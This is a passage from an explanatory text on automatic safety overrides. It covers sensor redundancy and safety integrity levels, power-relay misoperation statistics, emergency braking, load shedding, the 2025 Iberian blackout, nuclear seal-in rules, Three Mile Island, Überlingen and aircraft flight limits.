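These standard approximations hold when failures are rare and independent. But a single cause can disable several sensors at once, such as a blocked pipe they share, a common software fault, or a technician calibrating them all wrongly. Engineers often assume that a fixed fraction $\beta$ of failures affects every sensor together. This adds roughly $\beta\lambda T/2$ to the probability of failure on demand, however many sensors there are.

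The next table assumes one dangerous failure per million hours, one false signal per 100,000 hours for each sensor, yearly tests and a repair time of 24 hours.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, all failures independent | Failure on demand, 5% common cause | Time between false trips, all independent | Time between false trips, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.44% | 0.44% | 11 years | 11 years |
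| One of two | 0.0026% | 0.024% | 6 years | 6 years |
| Two of three | 0.0077% | 0.029% | 7,900 years | 220 years |

If the sensors fail independently, the second sensor makes the override about 170 times less likely to fail. If 5% of failures have a common cause, it makes the override only 18 times less likely to fail. Common causes then account for about 90% of the remaining risk in the one-of-two arrangement and 76% in the two-of-three arrangement, so adding a fourth identical sensor would help very little. Using a different kind of sensor, or having different people calibrate each one, reduces the share of failures with a common cause.

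Common causes of sensor failure also make two-of-three voting more attractive. If sensors failed only independently, it would miss three times as many emergencies as one-of-two voting, but with common causes included, the difference is small. It still causes far fewer false trips, and technicians can take one sensor out for testing without disabling the override.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target for how reliably an override must work. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 define four levels. For an override that is seldom needed, the levels correspond to these probabilities of failure on demand:

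- SIL 1: from 1% to 10%
- SIL 2: from 0.1% to 1%
- SIL 3: from 0.01% to 0.1%
- SIL 4: from 0.001% to 0.01%

The single sensor in the example falls in the SIL 2 range. The redundant arrangements would reach SIL 4 if all failures were independent, but common-cause failures lower them to SIL 3. An engineer who leaves out that 5% would claim a rating one level too high.

The target applies to the complete override, including the logic and the valve or brake that carries out the action. If three sensors control a single valve that has the same failure rate as one sensor, the valve alone contributes 0.44% and the override falls back to SIL 2. The standards add requirements for how engineers design and check the system, because errors in software or specifications do not follow these formulas.

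A safety integrity level (SIL) does not limit false trips. A plant can meet its SIL target with a one-of-two arrangement that falsely shuts it down every six years, so the designer has to specify an acceptable false-trip rate separately.

### How often protective relays are wrong

The power industry has some of the best records of automatic overrides in service. In its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the North American grid, counts as misoperations both missed emergencies and false trips, whether or not there was a fault at the time. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of protection-system operations.

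WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) covers the grid of western North America. The table compares its figures with those for two other regions, from MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) and Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* (2026), and with the continental total in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025).

| Area and period | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
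|---|---|---|---|
| Western grid, fourth quarter of 2025 | 53 | 1,223 | 4.3% |
| MRO region (north-central), 2025 | 198 | 3,127 | 6.3% |
| Texas, 2025 | Not given | Not given | 6.0% |
| North America, 2024 | 1,085 | 19,370 | 5.6% |

The continental count for 2024 was the lowest in five years, down from 1,170 in 2020. NERC published its review of 2025 in June 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026), so the 2024 total is not the most recent.

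When these relays fire, they are right far more often than the controller in the first example, which was wrong 99% of the time it fired. An activation is more likely to be genuine because faults on power lines are common and the current in a short circuit usually looks very different from normal current.

Most misoperations are false trips. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, analysed NERC's records for the US Department of Energy and found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. Roughly half happened during a fault, when a relay disconnected something it should have left alone, and the rest happened with no fault. In the western figures for late 2025, six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC did not divide the other 47 by type.

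WECC considers those six more severe than unnecessary trips, because the fault stays on the system for longer and more distant equipment has to clear it. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case in which a protection system failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. On NERC's impact score, which runs from about 0.3 to 1, the case scored 0.94. But a designer can't use this score for the losses in the threshold formula. The score adds up weights for voltage, equipment, cause and type of misoperation, and its highest value is only about three times its lowest, whereas real losses can differ by a factor of thousands.

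A false trip can also be disastrous. Sticht recounts that the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario began when a relay with a faulty setting disconnected a transmission line. Other heavily loaded lines then failed, and about 30 million people lost power. The same false trip would have caused much less loss on a lightly loaded grid. A fixed trip setting therefore reflects an average of losses that change from hour to hour.

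NERC attributed 43% of misoperations in 2024 to human performance, including 26% to incorrect settings. In the west, WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) put the human share at 57%. Incorrect settings there rose from 55 cases in 2023 to 88 in 2024, possibly because engineers were installing unfamiliar digital relays while experienced staff were leaving. A second relay gives little protection if the same engineer enters the same wrong setting in both.

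The causes of misoperations differ between regions. Texas RE attributed 25% of misoperations in Texas in 2025 to errors in settings, logic or design, 18% to the circuits that supply current and voltage measurements, and 17% to unknown causes. Misoperations with unknown causes are the most likely to recur, since nobody knows what to repair. Utilities must review misoperations and correct their causes, but they can't correct a cause they haven't found.

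The misoperation rate can mislead when the number of operations changes. MRO explains that misoperations without a fault do not vary with the number of correct operations, so they raise the rate in years with fewer correct operations. In the north-eastern region, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024, while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. The rate rose from 8.3% to 12.3%, but it would have reached only 10.9% if operations had stayed the same. About a third of the increase therefore came from the fall in operations. NERC attributes part of the rest to flooding, repeated failures of the same equipment and a change in how one company reported.

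Misoperations also contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024. A storm or an equipment failure may have started some of these events before a misoperation made them worse. In Texas, misoperations contributed to only one event in NERC's categories in 2025.

### Automatic emergency braking in cars

A car with automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver does not. It has to distinguish a stopped car in its path from a metal sign, a bridge or a car in the next lane, usually within a second or two.

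Waiting gives the system better evidence of whether the driver will steer away, but it also makes braking less effective. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so the brakes must act when the obstacle is at least 1.25 seconds away at that speed. If they act at 0.8 seconds, the car has only 16 metres left and hits the obstacle at 12 metres per second, with 64% of its kinetic energy removed. Uber's engineers suppressed braking for a second in a test car to avoid reacting to false alarms.

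Automatic braking has substantially reduced crashes. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared police-reported crash rates. Cars with a warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead about 50% less often than cars with neither, while cars with only a warning did so 27% less often. In 2025, PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported a 49% reduction for automatic braking. The reduction grew from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in model years 2021–2023.

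The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found a reduction of about 27% in crashes with pedestrians, but no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. PARTS found a reduction of only 9%.

None of these percentages measures the harm from false braking. They cover only crashes in which the equipped car hit something, so they leave out those in which it braked for no reason and was hit from behind. A full comparison would have to count both kinds of crash.

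Drivers' complaints about false braking have led to several NHTSA investigations. One, opened in 2019, covered Nissan Rogue cars, whose systems could react to certain railway crossings, bridges and low traffic lights. Another, opened in 2022, covered about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Many of those complaints involved cruise control, which is part of normal control rather than an emergency override. In 2024, NHTSA expanded an investigation of Honda's emergency braking to nearly three million vehicles. Complaints can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs, because many drivers never report false braking and some report braking that was justified.

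NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. As issued, it gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, but it does not have to prevent the crash at the highest speeds.

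The requirement to avoid contact at 62 mph means the system must trigger earlier. With the same braking as before, the car must start to brake about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, when many drivers could still steer around it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, argued that cars would brake earlier than other drivers expect and that this would cause more rear-end collisions. It challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. Designers working from the 2024 text may need to check for later changes to its requirements and dates.

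The standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 mph (80 km/h) over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, the automatic system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

These tests can catch a design that mistakes a common object for an obstacle, but they are a poor measure of how often a car will brake falsely in traffic. Even after 100 runs over the steel plate without false braking, the true rate could be up to about 3% per run, at 95% confidence. Much lower rates matter on the road. A model that braked falsely once in 50,000 miles could pass both tests, yet a million such cars driving 12,000 miles a year each would brake falsely 240,000 times a year.

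## Limiting what the override may do

Designers limit what an override can do as well as what can trigger it, because better sensors and settings make false trips rarer but do not eliminate them. The harm from a false trip depends on the action the override takes. A car that mistakenly brakes gently for half a second may only startle its driver, but one that stops dead on a motorway may cause a pile-up.

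### Limits on the action

The most basic limit is a fixed list of permitted actions. A train protection system can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes, but it can't speed the train up, open the doors or change the route. Engineers can check each listed action against the situations that might trigger it. But the controller can do nothing about an emergency that requires an action not on the list.

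Designers can also cap the size of the action, as long as the override can still prevent the harm. Capping the car's braking in the earlier example at 2 metres per second squared instead of 8 would lengthen its stopping distance from 25 metres to 100. A false activation would then brake the car only gently, but the override would prevent few collisions.

Limiting how long an override lasts returns control to the operator. The ground collision avoidance system Auto-GCAS flies its escape manoeuvre only until the aircraft is clear of the ground. If it kept pulling up, the aircraft would lose speed and could stall.

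A small action can also do great harm if it repeats. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it, so several moderate movements could add up to a dive. Utilities limit how many times an automatic recloser can try to reconnect a power line after a fault. Retrying works if the cause was brief, such as a branch brushing the wire, but after a few failed attempts the recloser leaves the line disconnected until someone inspects it.

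Reversible actions are easier to permit. A driver can restart a train soon after a false trip, but a pilot whose emergency parachute has opened can't repack it and keep flying. In the threshold formula, the loss from a false trip is lower when the action is reversible, so the override can fire on weaker evidence.

Designers can limit an override's geographic reach. A relay that can open only one line does less damage when it acts in error than a central controller that can open every breaker in a region. But many local actions can together cause a widespread outage, as in the 2003 North American blackout, when relays disconnected one line after another.

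### Safe states

All these limits are easier to set when the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without harm. For a train, this is usually standing still. The list of permitted actions can then be very short, and the brakes can stay on for as long as necessary. Repeating the command does nothing to a stationary train, and a false trip mainly causes a delay. Without a safe state, the designer has to decide how strongly, how long and how often the override may act, and each limit can be too loose or too tight.

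Automatic train protection makes good use of the safe state. Under ETCS, the European standard for train control, the on-board computer warns a driver who is going slightly too fast and applies the brakes if the speed rises further above the limit. It uses the emergency brake only if nothing milder will stop the train in time, so drivers who brake properly never trigger it.

A train can also reach its safe state when equipment fails. If a brake pipe bursts, for example, the loss of air pressure applies the brakes. But a stopped train is safe only if nothing runs into it from behind, so the signalling system has to keep other trains out of that section of track.

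In a tunnel fire, stopping can be the worst response. In November 2000, a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria burned through hydraulic lines. The loss of pressure automatically stopped the train inside the tunnel, and the fire killed 155 people. A stopped train is safe almost everywhere else. ETCS lets railways mark tunnels and bridges as places where drivers should avoid stopping, and some trains let the driver postpone braking in a tunnel after a passenger pulls the emergency handle. Road vehicles need exceptions too. Pulling over is usually safe, but a Cruise robotaxi did it while dragging a pedestrian.

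An aircraft cannot safely stop until it has landed, so the best an override can do is return it to stable flight, away from the ground and other aircraft, and give control back to the pilot. The aircraft then stays safe only while it has fuel and someone able to fly it.

A power grid can't be made safe by switching it off either, because a blackout is the harm that operators are trying to prevent. A blackout stops trains, traffic lights and telephone networks, and many power stations need electricity from outside to start again. Overrides on a grid therefore disconnect part of it to keep the rest running.

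### Automatic load shedding

Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers when the grid has too little generation. Generators across a grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning machines make up the difference from their stored energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency. At about 47.5 Hz, power stations may start to disconnect to prevent damage to their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

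Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers as it falls. The EU's emergency code for electricity grids requires continental countries to shed at least 5% of national load by 49.0 Hz and about 45% by 48.0 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Texas starts at 59.3 Hz and sheds at least 25% by 58.5 Hz. The table shows an invented scheme that fits the European limits.

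| Frequency | Load shed at this step | Total shed |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.8 Hz | 8% | 13% |
| 48.6 Hz | 8% | 21% |
| 48.4 Hz | 8% | 29% |
| 48.2 Hz | 8% | 37% |
| 48.0 Hz | 8% | 45% |

The rate at which the frequency falls is roughly

$$\frac{f_0}{2H}\times\frac{\text{shortage}}{\text{load}}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the whole load. Suppose $H$ is 4 seconds and a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses generation equal to 10% of its load. The frequency falls by about 0.63 Hz a second.

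1. After 1.6 seconds, the frequency reaches 49.0 Hz and relays disconnect 5% of the load. This halves the shortage, so the frequency falls half as fast.
2. About 0.6 seconds later, it reaches 48.8 Hz and relays disconnect another 8%. Generation now exceeds demand by 3% of the original load, and the frequency starts to rise.
3. The remaining generators adjust their output to bring the frequency back towards 50 Hz.
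4. Control-room operators reconnect customers in stages once there is enough generation.

The calculation leaves out the time the breakers take to open and the help from other generators. It still shows why nobody asks for approval first, because the whole emergency is over in little more than two seconds. The scheme also limits the harm from a small shortage by disconnecting more customers only if the earlier steps were not enough.

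Load shedding fails if the shortage is too large or develops too fast. If the same grid lost half its generation, the frequency would reach 47.5 Hz in 0.8 seconds, and shedding 45% of the load would still not close the gap. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes a similar but smaller failure in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). After a wire broke on a 400 kV line and generation fell unexpectedly, further lines tripped and cut off part of the country from the rest of the grid. The gap between generation and load was too large for automatic load shedding to keep that area from collapsing.

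The relays can also disconnect a different share of load than planned. Suppose customers on one feeder line use 10 MW while their rooftop solar panels produce 8 MW. Disconnecting the line relieves the grid of only 2 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. According to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, load shedding has increasingly disconnected less than expected in major events over the past five years. EPRI reports that some grid operators now display the load available for shedding in their control rooms.

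### Remedial action schemes

Load shedding responds to a shortage whatever its cause. A remedial action scheme is a pre-planned automatic response to specified grid conditions, such as the loss of a particular line.

Suppose a power station sends 1,400 MW over two lines that can each carry 1,000 MW. If one line fails, all 1,400 MW flows through the other, which will overheat. A remedial action scheme detects the failure and disconnects a 400 MW generator at the station. Without the scheme, operators would have to hold the station's output to 1,000 MW all day in case a line failed. The scheme lets the owner sell another 400 MW without building a third line, but the grid then depends on the scheme working.

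NERC's standard PRC-012-2 requires a review before a remedial action scheme enters service. The owner describes the scheme and the studies behind it to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator normally has four months to respond in writing. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies and get its approval before putting the scheme into service. Changing what an existing scheme does, or retiring it, requires the same review.

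The standard requires the grid to perform as required even if one component of the scheme fails when the scheme is needed, which often means duplicating equipment. If one faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without a spreading failure and with voltages and line loads within limits. In the example, engineers would have to show that the grid can withstand losing the 400 MW generator by mistake. Schemes that the coordinator classes as having limited impact are exempt from these single-component requirements, but their failure or false operation must not cause a spreading collapse.

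Planners must also re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, including how it interacts with other schemes and protection systems. A response that was harmless when they designed it may become dangerous as power stations close and solar plants open.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain. In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report, which ENTSO-E summarises in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found that a combination of causes led to the blackout, which was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

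The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long, lightly loaded line supplies it, a shunt reactor (a large coil connected to the grid) absorbs it, and generators can do either.

Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. When a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. If it disconnected, it absorbed none.

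In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, followed an agreed procedure by reducing exports and connecting more lines. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because each line was carrying less power. The UK Energy Research Centre, in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, takes this as a warning to check established procedures for unintended effects as the grid changes.

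The swings had also caused moments of low voltage, when the operators disconnected some shunt reactors. They began to reconnect reactors at 12:22, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). They also asked for a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

The table combines the ENTSO-E summary with the fuller timeline in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

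| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rose as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz tripped, disconnecting 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces tripped, disconnecting 928 MW. |
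| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started. |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and France disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stopped carrying power and the grid collapsed. |

The three large trips removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Each one also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped.

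Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. By 12:33:18, generation losses had reached about 2.5 GW, roughly 8% of the load in Spain and Portugal. A scheme that can shed 45% of load could cover a shortage of that size if it stopped growing. But the voltage was still rising and more generators were disconnecting. EPRI explains that disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less load. Disconnecting power stations tends to raise it too, so neither of the usual emergency actions was a good remedy.

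More spinning machinery would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the panel's simulations showed that it would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. A larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Protecting one plant at the expense of the grid

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV. This was within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. The relay was measuring the voltage on the transformer's other side, which had risen above the relay's setting.

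The panel found that many protection settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected below the voltage they had to withstand, and some did so without a delay to let a brief spike pass. The trade site Digital Substation reported that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements. The full number is uncertain because some plant owners had no fault records, as pv magazine reported.

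Some danger would have remained even with correct settings. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A voltage at the top of the permitted range could therefore be at or just below the point where plants were allowed to disconnect.

The threshold formula shows why a setting that suits one plant can be wrong for the grid. Suppose a false trip costs the owner one unit in lost sales, while staying connected during a real overvoltage would cause 1,000 units of damage to the plant. The owner's best choice is to disconnect if the chance of a real overvoltage exceeds 0.1%. Now suppose each false trip also makes a blackout more likely, which adds 1,000 units of expected loss for everyone else. With that loss included, the plant should disconnect only if the chance exceeds about 50%.

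Limiting each override to one plant did not help, because all the plants responded to the same rising voltage. Designers who approve many small overrides therefore need to study what happens if the overrides all fire together. A short delay before tripping is one remedy, provided the equipment can withstand the extra voltage for that long.

### Reactors that operators switched by hand

When the voltage began its final rise at 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to choose and switch the rest by hand. They had 57 seconds before the first large trip and another 22 before the grid began to lose synchronism with Europe. That was too little time for any switching that required them to assess the situation first.

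The operators were already busy that morning, when EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage. The software that checks whether the grid is secure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so after several quick changes, operators may be relying on outdated results.

Switching a shunt reactor is easy to automate under the limits described above because the action is local, fixed in size and reversible by the operator. In Spain, a person had to switch the reactors, even though the more drastic action of disconnecting a power station was automatic.

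Other countries automate this switching. EPRI reports that France's grid operator uses automatic switching for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. The controllers need careful coordination, though, because switching too many reactors at once could make the voltage too low.

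It is uncertain whether automatic reactors alone would have kept the Iberian grid running. Red Eléctrica argues that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace power stations that adjust their reactive power continuously. A reactor is either on or off, so it is less suited to controlling a fast-changing voltage.

### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica and the generating companies give different accounts of the blackout. In its report of June 2025, Red Eléctrica said that generators had disconnected incorrectly and that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required. The company had planned the day assuming they would comply. After the panel's final report, it said it "did not fail", as quoted in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

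Aelec, whose members include the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, says its members' plants met their obligations. It argues that Red Eléctrica was responsible for controlling the voltage and had enough power stations available but chose not to use them (Spain in English, 2026). Endesa's chief executive, José Bogas, has also said that Red Eléctrica reacted too late and was mainly to blame (Energy Market Price, 2026).

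The panel did not assign liability, and its findings support parts of both accounts. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and some plants disconnected too early. But the reactors were too slow, and the permitted voltage range left little margin. The rules also did not specify how conventional generators should respond to fast changes, and set no financial penalty for falling short.

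Two of the main technical sources have connections to the parties. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which notes that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. Red Eléctrica is a member of ENTSO-E and had an expert on the panel, although experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) says the Spanish government's own report found both planning failures and premature disconnections.

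### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that grid operators check the protection settings of power plants rather than assume they are correct. The checks should cover the voltage at which a plant disconnects, the minimum delay and the point where the relay measures the voltage. A transformer that serves several plants should withstand at least as much as the most robust of them. Otherwise it will disconnect plants that could have stayed on.

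Grid operators should also investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, because a plant that disconnects too early during a minor disturbance reveals a bad setting while the loss is still small. Small solar installations are too numerous to check one by one, so the panel wants technical rules that require them to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage.

The panel also recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and a normal voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain, as in the rest of Europe. It wants defence plans, the grid's last line of automatic protection, to detect and respond to fast voltage changes as well as falling frequency. Load-shedding relays could use "reverse-power blocking", which keeps a local network connected when it is sending power to the grid.

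Defence plans for high voltage will be harder to design than load shedding. EPRI suggests that automatic schemes could order large batteries to charge or change the amount of reactive power that plants absorb. A scheme could also black out the affected area to save the rest of the grid, but EPRI calls this very risky and prefers permanent equipment that controls voltage continuously.

The recommendations are voluntary. Spain has already changed one of the rules involved so that renewable plants can help control voltage. Solar and renewable energy associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) say the change took full effect on 17 March 2026, three days before the panel published its report.

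## Deciding who prevails when operator and controller disagree

The trips spread across the Spanish grid too quickly for anyone to dispute them. When an override lasts longer, the operator may judge it to be wrong and try to stop it. The valve or brake can follow only one command, so the designer has to choose in advance whether the operator's or the controller's takes priority.

### Four rules for a conflict

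Designers have four main choices:

- The override always wins. The operator can't cancel it or go beyond its limits.
- The override wins until it has finished. The operator can then reset it.
- The operator can overpower the override with effort, for example by pushing hard on a control.
- The operator can cancel the override at once, for example by pressing a button.

An override that the operator cannot cancel protects people when the operator is the source of the danger. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?*, give the example of Germanwings Flight 9525, which its co-pilot deliberately crashed in the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people on board. A button for cancelling false activations would also let a suicidal pilot cancel a genuine one. But an override only protects against the dangers its designers built it to prevent. The Germanwings aircraft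 was an Airbus A320, whose computers normally prevent stalls and very steep banking. The co-pilot crashed it without exceeding those limits.

Letting an override finish prevents half-completed actions. A valve that stops halfway may neither contain a leak nor let enough coolant through. Waiting for the override to finish also gives the crew time to diagnose the problem before they intervene.

If overruling the controller takes effort, the operator is less likely to do it by accident or on impulse, but can still act in a situation that nobody foresaw.

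Letting the operator cancel immediately suits an override that can do harm within seconds when it is wrong. If a car brakes for a shadow on a motorway, the driver has to stop the braking before the lorry behind hits the car. Many cars therefore cancel emergency braking when the driver presses the accelerator hard or steers sharply.

Inagaki's idea of approval in advance settles who may start an action, but the designer still has to settle who may stop it.

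### Completing a protective action

IEEE 603, an engineering standard for safety systems at American nuclear plants, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, whether a person or the automatic system started it. Operators must then take deliberate action to return the system to normal. US regulations have long included the standard's 1991 edition. A draft guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), explains how plants would apply the 2018 edition. The edition that a plant must follow depends partly on when it was licensed.

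Engineers use a seal-in, a circuit that maintains a command after its triggering signal has gone, so that an action runs to completion. For example, high steam flow might trigger a valve to close. As the valve closes, the flow drops below the trip setting. Without a seal-in, the command would then end, and the valve might stop halfway or reopen.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to look for seal-ins in a plant's logic diagrams. It allows a designer to delay the seal-in, or to withhold it until the system confirms that the command is valid, as long as the system still responds in time. This way, a brief electrical disturbance does not have to commit the plant to a full shutdown sequence.

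The design of NuScale's small reactor shows how this works for one steam valve, according to the safety report filed with the NRC.

1. Two electrically operated controls, one in each half of the protection system, hold the valve open. Cutting the power to either one closes it.
2. The seal-in keeps the closing command in force until a position sensor shows that the valve has closed.
3. The valve reopens only when both controls have power again. Normal control equipment can't operate it until the operators enable that equipment with a switch.

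The NRC's review confirmed that the electronics complete their part within a second. An operator therefore has no realistic chance to interrupt them.

IEEE 603 still lets operators intervene deliberately. It mainly prevents an action from undoing itself and operators from ending it by accident. Railways use a similar rule. If a train passes a stop signal, ETCS brakes it to a standstill, and the driver must acknowledge this before moving again.

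A closed valve and a stopped train are clear end points. Emergency cooling has none, so someone has to decide when to reduce it.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania wrongly overrode an automatic safety system within minutes of the start of an accident on 28 March 1979. Early that morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor tripped within seconds, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and the water that cooled the core began to escape through it.

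After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps. Within another three minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other.

They had reasons for doing this. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and the open valve was drawing water up into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure.

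Other readings pointed to a leak. The pressure was falling while the tank filled, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. The operators discounted the hot pipe because the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted. Little radiation reached the public. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

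Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when a similar valve stuck open. Their reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

A rule of completion wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the pumps had started and the valves had opened before the operators intervened, so the automatic sequence was already complete. The NRC instead let operators of similar reactors countermand the override and reduce the flow only if certain criteria were met. One was that the coolant had to be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point, a margin that showed whether steam was likely to form around the core.

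### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, about 43 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

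The 757's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS is not an override, but the crew still had to choose between its instruction and the controller's. TCAS had better information because it measured the other aircraft's position about once a second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed much more slowly. The two TCAS units had also coordinated their instructions so that the aircraft would move in opposite directions. Because one crew disobeyed TCAS, the other crew flew into the same airspace by obeying it.

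The controller did not know several things:

- TCAS had given both crews instructions. The system did not send them to the ground, and he did not take in the 757 crew's radio report.
- Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on his display.
- Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger and were trying to phone him, but the maintenance had also affected his telephone lines.

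The controller was also working at two stations while a colleague rested, and was guiding a delayed airliner to another airport. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The crew could not have known how little he could see, and controllers usually see more of the traffic than pilots do.

The pilots' documents were inconsistent about whether TCAS or the controller had priority. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. In 2003, international rules began requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Engineers also improved the software so that it can reverse its instructions if one aircraft moves the wrong way.

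### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

The Tupolev's crew could disobey TCAS because the system had no control over the aircraft. Airliners with electronic flight controls can limit the pilots directly, and Airbus and Boeing have chosen different rules for those limits.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent it from banking more than 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also keep it below 2.5 g, where g is the force of gravity, and limit its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if this angle becomes too large.

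Boeing uses soft limits on aircraft such as the 777. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

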